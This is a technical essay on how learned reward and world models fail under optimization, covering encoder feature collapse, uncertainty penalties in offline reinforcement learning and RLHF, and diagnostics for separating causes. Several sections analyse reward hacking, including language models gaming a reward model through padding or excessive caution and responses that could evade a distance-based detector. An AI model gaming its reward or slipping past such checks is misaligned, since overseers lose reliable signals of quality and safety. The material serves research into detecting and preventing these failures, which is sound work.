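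If $u$ were instead the distance from the state itself to the data, each unit of $y$ would raise the predicted reward by 0.5 and the penalty by 5. The policy would stay at $(1, 0)$, which is the best state under the true reward. This penalty works here because moving away from the data lowers the penalized reward, even though the penalty is not an upper bound on the error. At $(0.5, 10)$, the penalty is 50 and the error is 105.

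### When the reward model uses the same encoder

In the example, the reward model depended on $y$ in a way that the penalty could not detect. Many systems instead use one encoder for both. The predicted reward is then $\hat r(s) = g(f(s))$ for some function $g$, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla \tilde r(s) = J(s)^\top \left[\nabla g(f(s)) - \lambda \nabla h(f(s))\right].$$

The predicted reward is flat in every direction where the penalty is flat, so its gradient has no component in the null space. Nothing therefore pushes the policy along the collapsed directions, and the simple account, in which the policy raises predicted reward by moving in directions the penalty doesn't cover, doesn't apply.

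Reward models for language models provide a real case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's preferences between responses, and training then adjusts the language model to score well on it. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compute both quantities from the reward model's last-layer features $e$:

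$$\hat r = \phi^\top e, \qquad u = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}.$$

Here $\phi$ is a vector of learned weights, $b$ is a scaling constant, and $M$ summarizes the features of all the training responses. The uncertainty is small when $e$ points in directions that are common in the training data. Two responses with the same $e$ get the same predicted reward and uncertainty, however different their text is.

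The danger in a shared encoder is aliasing, where states that differ in important ways have the same features. Suppose the reward model in the two-coordinate example uses only $z$. It fits the data by predicting a reward of $z$, and the penalized reward is highest at $z = 1$. The states $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 50)$ both have $z = 1$. Their true rewards are 1 and −2,499.5, but the training objective does not distinguish between them, so the policy goes to whichever is easier to reach.

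The easier way to reach a given feature value is sometimes harmless. If we could adjust the state directly by gradient ascent from $(0.5, 0)$, it would move in the direction $(1,\ 0.01)$ and arrive very close to $(1, 0)$. But suppose that one action raises $x$ by 0.05 and another raises $y$ by 10. Reaching $z = 1$ takes ten steps with the first action and five with the second. With discounting, the faster route has the higher predicted return, and it ends at $(0.5, 50)$. The feature value there is already the best possible, so the policy can't increase its predicted return by leaving.

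A better predictor can't solve this. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this claim for models that predict the next state from features. If two observations of different states have the same features, but the same action leads to different next states, no predictor is right about both. The paper is about attackers who alter images slightly, but the reasoning is the same however the observations are selected. It also applies to every member of an ensemble that shares the encoder, so the members may agree on a wrong prediction.

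Aliasing is most likely for information that the training task doesn't need. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. It notes that some models learn only rewards, values and other quantities useful for planning, so they can drop such facts. It also warns that shared representations create common-mode failures, in which a single fault disables several components at once. In feature collapse, the same lost distinction makes the reward prediction wrong and keeps the penalty from detecting the error.

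Mathematical guarantees for these penalties generally rely on assumptions that rule out harmful aliasing. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove that, with high probability, a penalty of the same form as Zhang and colleagues' is at least as large as the error everywhere. Their proof covers environments where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. In such an environment, two state-action pairs with the same features must have the same expected reward and the same distribution of next states, which a learned encoder does not guarantee.

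Zhang and colleagues give their own bound, which assumes an infinitely wide network. Under this bound, the error in the predicted reward is at most $u$ plus a constant, which they leave out when comparing responses. But suppose two responses share features and their true rewards differ by $\Delta$. The model predicts the same reward for both, so its prediction must be wrong by at least $\Delta/2$ for one of them. This error remains even with the best possible weights $\phi$, so it belongs to the constant and the penalty does not include it.

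However, training also penalizes the language model for moving away from its original probabilities over text, and this protection does not depend on the reward model's features. If a sensible response and a strange one have the same features, the penalty favors the one that the original model was more likely to write.

### Latent models and models of the raw state

The table compares three arrangements in the two-coordinate example, with $x$ between 0 and 1, $y$ between 0 and 100 and $\lambda = 5$.

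| Inputs to the reward model and the penalty | Best state under the penalized reward | Penalized reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model uses $(x, y)$, penalty uses $z$ | $(0, 100)$ | 50 | −10,000 |
| Both use $z$ | Any state with $z = 1$ | 1 | From 1 down to −10,000 |
| Both use $(x, y)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |

The first row also describes separate encoders that drop different information. If the penalty's encoder drops information that the reward model's encoder keeps, changes in that information can raise the predicted reward without affecting the penalty.

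The table covers only a single step. Over many steps, the policy maximizes predicted return, which also depends on the dynamics model. Suppose the reward model and the penalty both use $z$, but the dynamics model uses the raw state and wrongly predicts that a large $y$ now leads to a large $x$ later. The immediate reward then does not change along the collapsed direction, but the predicted return increases. Sharing an encoder between the reward model and the penalty therefore removes the policy's incentive to move in that direction only if the dynamics model uses the same features.

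*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduces LOMPO, a method whose policy, value estimates and uncertainty penalty all use the same features. LOMPO encodes camera images into a latent state, a compact feature vector. It trains several dynamics models on latent states and uses their disagreement as the penalty. The common latent space gives the models a shared description of the state and avoids the need to train an ensemble that predicts images. LOMPO did well on simulated tasks and on closing a drawer with a real robot. But its guarantee assumes that the next latent state depends only on the current latent state and the action. This assumption fails if two real states share a latent state but behave differently.

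A latent model uses the encoder only at the start of an imagined rollout, then predicts each new latent state directly. The policy therefore cannot search for images that fool the encoder during training. It may instead learn actions whose real consequences the features omit, and encounter the aliased states only after deployment.

Disagreement between the dynamics models can still flag an unfamiliar action in a familiar latent state. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) notes that such combinations can produce hallucinated transitions that allow a safety policy to overestimate safety, so it includes epistemic uncertainty in the safety margin. But if the latent state and the action both look familiar, disagreement gives no warning.

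Latent penalties can also be too low for other reasons. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) found that a model trained on expert data had unexpectedly low uncertainty on a random policy's states, possibly because the model's ensemble predicted only part of the latent state.

Models that take the raw state as input don't rely on a shared encoder. In Yu and colleagues' method, each network in the ensemble receives the full state, and the penalty is the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. A network can still lose a coordinate in its own hidden layers, but the penalty misses a novel state only if every network predicts a small standard deviation there. This can happen because they all learn from the same data. Suh and colleagues show that penalties based on ensemble disagreement can also have local minima far from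 the data, where a gradient-based optimizer may get stuck.

Suh and colleagues prefer a smoothed distance from the raw input to the data. They prove that gradient descent on this distance ends at a data point as the smoothing shrinks to zero. If the distance were measured between collapsed features instead, gradient descent could stop at any input that has the same features as a data point, no matter how far the input is from that point.

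Distances between raw inputs can be used to bound the model's error. The error at an input is at most the error at the nearest data point plus the distance between them multiplied by the fastest rate at which the error can change. Distances between collapsed features give no such bound, because inputs with very different errors can map to the same features and so be at distance zero. However, raw distances mean little for camera images.

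### Why selection makes the problem worse

A penalty that fails on only a few states may still be inadequate, because an optimizer doesn't visit states at random. As with the ten equally good plans described earlier, the option with the highest estimate usually has a positive error. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, because the chosen policy and the errors depend on the same data. They show that a policy may pick an action only because the data contain few trials of it, which makes its estimate noisier.

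Suppose 100 actions all have a true average reward of 0, and each observed reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The data contain 100 trials of each of 99 actions but only one trial of the last. The highest estimate among the 99 is typically about 0.25, and the estimate for the action tried once exceeds it in about 40% of datasets. Subtracting two standard errors from each estimate reduces that share to about 2%. But if an encoder gives the action tried once the same features as a frequently tried one, it gets the same small penalty as the others, and it again ranks first in about 40% of datasets.

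We can describe the effect on a penalized policy in general. Let $r(s)$ be the true reward and $e(s) = \hat r(s) - r(s)$ the error in the prediction, which is positive when the prediction is too high. Then

$$\tilde r(s) = r(s) + \left[e(s) - \lambda u(s)\right].$$

Maximizing this favors states where the true reward is high, but also states where the bracket is large. The bracket is largest where the reward model overestimates the reward and the penalty underestimates that error, so optimization selects for states where both mistakes occur together. Either mistake alone may do little harm, because a large enough penalty offsets an overestimate, and a state with a low predicted reward doesn't attract the policy even if the penalty is missing.

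Rare failures matter so much because an optimizing policy selects the states with the highest penalized reward. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 novel states, all with a true reward of 0 and with independent prediction errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The subtracted penalty $\lambda u$ is 3 at 990 of these states, which is larger than almost any error, but 0 at the other ten because of feature collapse. If familiar states also have a penalty of 0, the penalty distinguishes novel from familiar states with an AUROC of 0.995. Yet the state with the highest penalized reward is one of the ten collapsed states about 97% of the time, and its predicted reward is about 1.5 too high on average.

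In practice, the errors depend on the collapse. With a shared encoder, a novel state gets the predicted reward of the familiar states it resembles in feature space. If the data come from a competent operator, many of the missing states are ones the operator avoided, such as falls and collisions, so aliasing will tend to give bad states high predicted rewards.

A policy can learn to use collapsed features without representing the penalty or aiming to evade it, because training reinforces whatever behavior raises the penalized reward. Wang and colleagues add that a policy can retain biases from imagined experience even when it no longer uses the model after deployment. Switching off the model would therefore not remove habits the policy had learned from collapsed features.

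## Have policies been observed exploiting feature collapse?

In several experiments, policies or similar optimizers have reached states where a learned model is badly wrong and its uncertainty score is low. None of these experiments shows that an encoder caused this by merging novel states with familiar ones, and another cause often explains the result at least as well. Showing that a policy exploited feature collapse would require finding a large model error, a low penalty, and features that match those of clearly different training inputs, all at the same states.

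### A car that reappears in a safe place

The closest case comes from robot safety. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a latent world model on camera images and used it to build a safety filter. This is a program that checks each action a robot's controller proposes and substitutes a fallback action if the proposed one looks unsafe. Let $\ell(z)$ be a learned safety score for the latent state $z$, positive when the state is safe and negative when it is a failure. The filter learns a value

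$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent state that the model predicts after action $a$. The value is the lowest safety score the robot passes through if it always takes the best available action, and the fallback policy takes that best action. The maximum over $a$ creates optimization pressure. If the model wrongly predicts a safe result for some action, $V$ rises and the fallback policy favors that action.

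One test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can turn left, turn right or go straight. In one illustration, the training data leaves out a failure region. As soon as the car enters that region, the model wrongly predicts that it jumps to a safe position outside. The final latent state is ordinary, although the car could not have got there.

For the measurements, Seo and colleagues defined failure as being more than 0.6 from the center line. They trained the model on 1,000 trajectories that never went that far, so the filter could recognize failures only through uncertainty. It treated a transition as a failure if the transition's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, which they set for each uncertainty measure using the same held-out safe trajectories. Since they knew the car's true dynamics, they could also compute exactly which states were unsafe.

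Their preferred measure uses ten networks that each predict a probability distribution $p_k$ over the next latent state:

$$u = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k).$$

Here $K$ is the number of networks and $H$ is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same distribution, $u$ is zero no matter how broad that distribution is, so $u$ does not include aleatoric uncertainty.

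| Uncertainty measure | Safe states recognized | Unsafe states recognized | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the predicted latent state | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Density of the latent state and action together | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Largest noise level that any network predicts | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the networks' mean predictions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Ensemble divergence (the formula above) | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

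When the filter used density on the latent state alone, it accepted 44% of unsafe states as safe. A sentence in the study's appendix instead describes the error as safe states being flagged as unfamiliar, but that is inconsistent with the study's numbers. When Seo and colleagues loosened the threshold for ensemble divergence, the share of unsafe states recognized fell from 0.95 to 0.43, while the share of safe states recognized rose to 0.98.

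The two density measures used the same kind of estimator and differed only in whether they included the action. Including it raised the share of unsafe states recognized from 0.56 to 0.87, probably because positions near the boundary and every individual action are common in the data, but steering outwards at the boundary is rare. That combination therefore looks unfamiliar even when the predicted result looks familiar.

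This resembles feature collapse, but the dynamics model, rather than the encoder, must have produced the familiar latent states. Imagined rollouts use the encoder only at their start, and the encoder received no images from beyond the boundary while the filter was training.

The remedy depends on this distinction. Suppose an encoder outputs the car's exact position and heading, so it merges no distinct states. A dynamics network trained only on positions within 0.6 of the center line could still predict a position of 0.3 for a car that is at 0.59 and driving outwards. A constraint on the encoder would not prevent this error, but a penalty on the state and action might, because it scores the prediction's inputs as well as its output.

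Seo and colleagues also provide some evidence about the encoder itself. They ran the filter on a real robot arm pulling blocks from a Jenga tower and changed what the cameras saw. When they changed the color of the target block, the ensemble divergence correctly stayed below its threshold, since the model's predictions remained reliable. When they changed the scene much more, the divergence exceeded the threshold and the robot stopped, so the encoder had not hidden those changes. However, these are a few illustrated examples, and the researchers chose the changes themselves.

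### Optimizing over latent states directly

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, an October 2026 follow-up by two of the same researchers, tests a latent density penalty against an optimizer. The method is meant to find actions that still work when something unobserved goes wrong, such as a spatula being more slippery than expected. It trains a second network to alter the world model's predictions in whatever way is worst for the robot. This network is penalized if the altered latent state has too low a density under the training data, or if the altered prediction is too far from the original.

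In a version of the car task where random disturbances push the car sideways, the filter misclassified 75.9% of safe states as unsafe without the density penalty, compared with 2.3% with it. Without the penalty, the network had found latent states that looked like failures but that the real car could not reach.

Another version reverses the objective, so the network alters predictions to make the car look as safe as possible. This is closer to what an exploiting policy does. Without the density penalty, the filter accepted 31.8% of unsafe states as safe, because the altered model predicted that the car could escape from almost anywhere. The penalty reduced this to 5.9%.

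The density penalty also helped in a simulated task where a robot arm slides one block onto another. The filtered robot succeeded in 73% of runs with the penalty but never completed the task without it, because the worst-case network wrongly predicted failure so often.

Density on latent states worked well in the follow-up, although it had failed in the earlier car experiment. The results are compatible because the follow-up's optimizer changes the latent state itself, and its false predictions tend to be unfamiliar latent states, which a density estimate can detect. It could not detect the false prediction in the earlier experiment because that was a familiar latent state in the wrong place. The two experiments also used different density estimators, and the follow-up's training data covered the car's behavior much more broadly.

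The follow-up does not test the encoder, because its optimizer starts from latent states and never has to produce an image or a real state. The paper acknowledges that the method cannot find outcomes the world model has not learned to represent. If the encoder has discarded the difference between a wet floor and a dry one, no change to the latent state will recover it.

### A policy trained against the penalty

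Seo and colleagues used the same task to test two different approaches, safety filters and policies that subtract a penalty from their reward. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions. A run counted as incomplete if time ran out before the robot succeeded or failed.

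| Filter on the robot's controller | Success | Failure | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Known failures only, no uncertainty measure | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| With density | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| With ensemble divergence | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| With variance of the networks' predictions | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The uncertainty measures reduced failures but left more runs incomplete. The variance measure had the lowest failure rate, with more than a quarter of its runs incomplete. A filter can prevent a robot from dropping anything by intervening constantly, but the robot may then not finish its task.

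The gap between density (0.24) and ensemble divergence (0.20) is only about twice its standard error, which doesn't include differences between training runs. Seo and colleagues attribute the weaker density result to densities being hard to estimate in high-dimensional latent spaces. The latent state has 1,536 numbers, so this explanation is plausible even without feature collapse.

They then trained a policy on the same images with the latent-space method LOMPO, using ensemble divergence as the penalty $u$ with a weight of $\lambda = 0.5$. The policy failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% of runs on a harder version of the task with different block sizes, weights and friction. Its trajectories also had large model errors, so the penalty had not kept the policy where the model was accurate.

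Of these results, this one is closest to the failure that feature collapse should produce. However, adding the safety filter to the finished policy reduced the failure rate to 26% on the standard task and 36% on the harder one, although many more runs were then incomplete. The filter used the same kind of ensemble divergence, but as a hard limit instead of a penalty traded off against reward. If collapsed features had kept the divergence low at the dangerous transitions, the limit would not have detected them either. The divergence was therefore probably high at many of these transitions, and the policy took them despite the penalty. This inference is not certain, because the filter also includes a classifier for known failures, which may account for some of the improvement.

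A small penalty weight may not deter a policy from exploiting a single error that yields a large false reward. Suppose one wrong transition takes the policy to a latent state that looks familiar and appears to earn 1 more per step than it should. The penalty applies once, but the false reward continues, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth up to 99. MOPO's guarantee uses a weight of 99 in this setting for the same reason. We cannot compare that number directly with 0.5, because ensemble divergence is in different units.

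The ANYmal D experiments showed that too small a penalty weight is enough on its own to make a policy exploit its model. Seo and colleagues describe only one penalty weight for their penalized policy, so the first explanation to rule out is that it was too small. In the harder version of the task, the camera also can't show a block's mass or friction, so two blocks can look identical but behave differently, and no encoder could tell them apart from a single image.

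### Penalties at states reached by exploitation

An earlier paper, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021), tested penalties directly on the states that model exploitation leads to. It used two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. The dynamics models took the robot's state as input, not camera images, so feature collapse could occur only in each network's hidden layers.

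Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the learned models without any penalty. They kept the five policies whose return the model overestimated most and recorded the states and actions on those policies' imagined trajectories. They then loaded each recorded state into the real simulator, applied the same action and compared the result with the model's prediction. This gave the true error at each step, which they could compare with what each penalty would have been.

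As a baseline, they measured the same relationship on datasets collected with other policies. The table shows the rank correlation between the penalty and the true error, which is 1 if the penalty ranks the errors perfectly and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploited states | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
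| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods (LOMPO) | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The three better penalties became much less accurate on HalfCheetah but hardly changed on Hopper. Tests on recorded data can therefore overstate, by an unpredictable amount, how well a penalty will work on states that a policy selects. These results do not identify the cause, because a correlation can fall either when the penalty misses more errors or when the errors at the exploited states are similar in size and so harder to rank.

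The test also covers only part of the optimization pressure on a penalized policy, because these policies were trained to maximize predicted reward without the penalty. A policy trained with the penalty would favor states with high predicted reward and a low penalty, so the correlation at the states it selects could be even lower. Lu and colleagues' replay method would also work for such a policy.

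In a second test of the penalties, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting the largest 10% of errors and 0.79 for detecting the 10% of states farthest from the training data. The penalty could therefore be low far from the data, and Lu and colleagues mention feature collapse as a known example of this.

They did not examine the networks' features, however, and they suggest a harmless explanation: the models may have been accurate at many of the distant states. The higher AUROC for errors fits this explanation, since the penalty tracked error more closely than it tracked distance. For the farthest 1% of states, the two AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.90 for distance and 0.93 for error. The test is therefore weak evidence for harmful collapse.

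Lu and colleagues also found that errors within a single rollout tend to come in short spikes. A rollout can contain one very inaccurate prediction and then return to states where the model is accurate, much like the car that jumped back to safety. An average over the rollout can therefore hide a single transition with a large error.

The study gives another reason for caution in interpreting a penalized policy's poor performance. On one Hopper dataset, its reimplementation of MOPO scored 24.9. A search for better settings raised the score to 105.8 with the same penalty formula. The new settings used a penalty weight of about 39, compared with the 1 and 5 tried for MOPO, as well as much longer rollouts and more networks. The gain may not come from the weight, because longer rollouts would help if Sims and colleagues are right that short ones leave some value estimates uncorrected. Either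 way, the low score did not show that this kind of penalty cannot detect errors.

### Over-optimized responses in a compressed reward model

The argument so far might suggest that compressing the features makes exploitation harder to detect. Reward models for language models provide evidence against this as a general rule. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM to discard information that does not help predict people's preferences. Its objective is

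$$I(S; Y) - \beta\, I(X; S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the response, $S$ is its compressed latent vector, $Y$ is the human preference and $I$ is mutual information. The first term rewards latent vectors that predict preferences. The second penalizes any other information about the response, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. This is the kind of information loss that can produce feature collapse, built in deliberately.

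Miao and colleagues then trained language models to score well on InfoRM. They used GPT-4 to identify responses that showed signs of reward hacking, or scoring well without being good, for example through padding or excessive caution. For each response, they measured the Mahalanobis distance $D(s)$ of its latent vector $s$ from those of responses written before this training. This distance is the square root of the single-Gaussian score described earlier. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the hacked responses had much larger distances than the normal ones. Miao and colleagues did not observe this pattern in a standard reward model without the compression.

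A partial explanation is that InfoRM computes the reward from the same latent vector as the distance. A policy cannot raise the reward without changing that vector, so its most extreme responses are likely to have unusual latent vectors. This is exploitation by extrapolation, in which the policy moves to parts of the latent space where the reward model has little data. In feature collapse, a bad response would have the same latent vector as a good one, so the distance could not distinguish them. The result therefore shows that compression does not always hide over-optimized responses, but it does not rule out collapse in InfoRM's latent space. The explanation also does not account for why the standard model showed no such separation, since that model's reward depends on its features too.

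Miao and colleagues next added the distance to the training objective as a penalty, so the policy maximized $r(x) - \lambda D(s)$, where $r(x)$ is InfoRM's reward for response $x$. The policy was thus trained directly against a feature-based uncertainty penalty from a single model. They used GPT-4 to compare its responses with those from InfoRM without the penalty. For the language model Llama2-7B, the penalized version won 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3% on prompts that test harmlessness. On prompts that test helpfulness, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%. The rest were ties.

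The penalty appears to help, at least by GPT-4's judgment. But these win rates don't measure whether hacked responses still have unusual latent vectors after the policy has trained against the distance. The penalty discourages extrapolation, so the remaining bad responses may be ones whose latent vectors look normal. Neither the penalty nor the detector would catch a high-reward response with a normal latent vector.

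Miao and colleagues also propose measuring the severity of reward hacking as the share of responses with distances so large that they would occur less than 1% of the time if latent vectors followed a Gaussian distribution. This is a reasonable warning sign when the policy trains only on reward. Once the policy also trains to reduce the distance, the share can fall even if the amount of hacking does not. A fair test would have people label responses from the penalized policy as hacked or normal, then calculate the distance's AUROC for separating the two groups. An AUROC close to 0.5 would mean that the distance no longer distinguished them.

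None of these experiments trains a policy against a single-model penalty whose encoder preserves input distances. InfoRM's encoder does nearly the opposite, since its training removes differences that don't predict preferences. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether preserving distances would help.

### Causes that look like collapse

Some penalties become too small on novel states even though their features are clearly novel. One example occurs when a method approximates a Gaussian process with a fixed number of random features, which are functions of the input chosen at random and never trained. If $\phi$ is the feature vector of a state and $\phi_i$ are those of the training points, then with prior and noise variances of 1, the uncertainty is

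$$u = \sqrt{\phi^\top \Big(I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi}.$$

Each training point adds information in the direction of its feature vector. With a fixed number of features, a large enough dataset adds some information in every direction, so uncertainty falls everywhere, even at states unlike any in the training data.

For example, suppose half of the training points have the feature vector $(0.995, 0.1)$ and the other half have $(0.995, -0.1)$. A novel state has the vector $(0, 1)$, which is far from both. The table shows $u$ for different amounts of data.

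| Training points | $u$ at the novel state | $u$ at a training point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0014 |

The uncertainty at the novel state falls by a factor of 70, although no training point has come closer to it. This drop is correct if the predicted quantity is a linear function of these features. If it isn't, the model can remain badly wrong at the novel state while the penalty falls towards zero. The uncertainty that Zhang and colleagues compute from a reward model's last layer has a similar form, so it can shrink in the same way unless its scaling constant grows with the data.

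In the example, the penalty at the novel state remains about seven times as large as at a training point when there is plenty of data, so increasing $\lambda$ as the dataset grows can restore it. Increasing $\lambda$ does not help with collapse, because if an encoder gives the novel state the same features as a training point, the two have equal penalties for any $\lambda$.

Random network distillation can also fail without feature collapse. This method trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed, and uses the remaining error as the penalty. The trained network may also reproduce those outputs on a novel state, which would make the penalty too small there. Even where the penalty is large, its slope may not lead back towards the data, as Suh and colleagues found with ensemble disagreement.

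### Checks that separate the causes

To find the cause, we first need the states where the penalty failed. In a simulator, we can find them with Lu and colleagues' replay method by running the trained policy in the learned model, repeating each imagined transition under the true dynamics, and keeping those with a large error and a low penalty. The policy should be trained against the penalty being tested, since another policy may not visit the same states.

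The **nearest training feature** test finds the training input whose features are closest to those of each of these states. The distance means little by itself, so the test compares it with the same distance for held-out familiar states. If the two distances are similar, but the nearest training input is clearly different from the state and leads to a different outcome, the encoder has merged states that it should have kept apart. If the features are far from the training data but the penalty is still low, the problem is in how the method turns features into a penalty. If the input itself is close to the training data, the model is inaccurate on familiar states.

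A latent world model needs one more comparison, because its predicted latent states come from the dynamics model rather than the encoder. We can take the same actions in the simulator, encode the resulting image, and compare that encoding with the predicted latent state. In the car experiment, a real image from beyond the boundary might have had unusual features even though the predicted latent state looked familiar. That would suggest the dynamics model was at fault. If both looked familiar, the encoder would also be at fault.

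The singular values of the encoder's Jacobian $J$ measure how much the encoder stretches or shrinks small changes in different directions. Very small singular values are not evidence of a problem by themselves, because any encoder that reduces dimension ignores some directions. The relevant directions are those in which the policy can move the state. If $v$ is such a direction, we can calculate $\lVert Jv \rVert$ at the exploited states and compare it with typical values on the data. A much smaller value means the encoder largely discards changes that the policy can make.

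However, a normal value does not rule out collapse. The encoder $f(x) = x^2$ gives 3 and −3 the same feature, even though its slope is nonzero at both points (6 and −6). The Jacobian describes only small changes around one input, so it can't show that two distant inputs have the same features, but the nearest-feature check can.

**Penalty on raw states.** The third check calculates the same kind of penalty from the raw state instead of the features. For image-based tasks, the raw state is the simulator's positions and velocities. If the raw-state penalty is high where the feature penalty is low, the features have lost information about novelty.

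| Cause | Features at the exploited state | Penalty on the raw state | Effect of a larger $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder collapse | Close to those of different training inputs | High | Little or none |
| Wrong predicted latent state | Familiar when predicted, but novel when encoded from the real image | High | Little if the penalty uses only the predicted state |
| Variance that shrinks with more data | Novel | Low if it uses the same method | Restores the penalty |
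| Penalty weight too small | Novel | High | Makes the policy avoid the state |

These checks examine a finished policy, so they can show that collapse is present but not that it caused the failure. To test the cause, we would train two policies that differ only in whether the penalty uses features or raw states. We would set each $\lambda$ so that both penalties have the same average on held-out data. If the raw-state penalty keeps its policy away from the high-error states and the feature penalty does not, the difference must come from what the encoder discards.

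## What would a bi-Lipschitz encoder guarantee?

An encoder $f$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants $0 < L_1 \le L_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$L_1\, d(x,x') \;\le\; d(f(x), f(x')) \;\le\; L_2\, d(x,x').$$

Here $d$ is a distance, usually the ordinary Euclidean one, between inputs on the outside and between features in the middle.

The lower bound rules out collapse. If two inputs have the same features, the middle term is zero, so the inputs must be identical. The bound also limits approximate collapse. With $L_1 = 0.1$, for example, inputs 50 apart have features at least 5 apart. For a small input change $v$, the bound becomes $\lVert Jv \rVert \ge L_1 \lVert v \rVert$, where $J$ is the encoder's Jacobian, so $J$ has no null space for a policy to use.

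The upper bound keeps similar inputs close together in feature space. Without it, the encoder could map a slightly noisy copy of a training image far from the original, and the penalty would wrongly flag the copy. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the properties given by the upper and lower bounds smoothness and sensitivity, respectively. Smoothness alone does not prevent collapse, because an encoder that gives every input the same features is perfectly smooth.

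### From distance awareness to good uncertainty

The best-known argument for the bi-Lipschitz condition is in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP combines a constrained encoder with a Gaussian process head.

A classifier may have to give class probabilities for any input, even though its training data cover only part of the input space. The true labels outside that part could be anything, so one approach is to choose the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. For a suitable loss, such as the Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome), the best strategy is provably to trust the model inside the training domain and give every class the same probability outside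 it. With ten classes, the uniform prediction scores 0.9 whatever the true label is. A prediction that puts 0.9 on one class and splits the rest evenly scores 1.79 if that class is wrong.

To follow this strategy, the model must distinguish inputs inside the training domain from those outside it. Liu and colleagues infer that it must be distance-aware, meaning that its uncertainty is a monotonic function of the input's average distance from the training data. They describe this as a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates. The minimax result is a theorem, but their inference from it to distance awareness is informal.

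Taken literally, their definition can also make empty space look as familiar as the data. Suppose half the data lie at −3 and half at 3. The average distance to the data is then 3 from both the empty midpoint and each cluster. The 2020 paper averages squared distances, which makes the midpoint (9) look more familiar than the clusters (18). The Gaussian process variance that SNGP actually computes avoids this problem because it depends mainly on nearby training points.

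To be distance-aware, a network needs an output layer that becomes more uncertain as features move away from the training features, and an encoder that makes feature distances reflect input distances. A Gaussian process head meets the output-layer requirement. An ordinary output layer does not, because its confidence depends on the features' distance from the boundary between classes, which can grow as an input moves away from the data. The bi-Lipschitz condition is meant to meet the encoder requirement.

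In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) tested a constrained encoder and a Gaussian process output layer, separately and together, on two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. With only the constrained encoder, the network stayed confident far from the data. With only the Gaussian process output layer, it was still confident near the novel test points, because the encoder had put them close to training points. With both, the network was uncertain away from the data, as intended.

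### Why residual blocks satisfy the condition

SNGP gets its bounds from residual connections. Suppose a block computes $f(x) = x + g(x)$, and $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c < 1$, so that $\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \le c \lVert x - x' \rVert$. The difference between two outputs is

$$f(x) - f(x') = (x - x') + (g(x) - g(x')).$$

The second bracket has length at most $c\lVert x - x' \rVert$. If it points the same way as the first, it adds at most that much, and if it points the opposite way, it cancels at most that much. Therefore

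$$(1-c)\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Each block's output is the next block's input, so the bounds multiply. A stack of $L$ blocks has $L_1 = (1-c)^L$ and $L_2 = (1+c)^L$.

The coefficient must be strictly below 1. The proposition in both SNGP papers also allows a value of exactly 1, but then the lower bound is zero and guarantees nothing. For example, $g(x) = -x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the residual block $x + g(x)$ outputs zero for every input.

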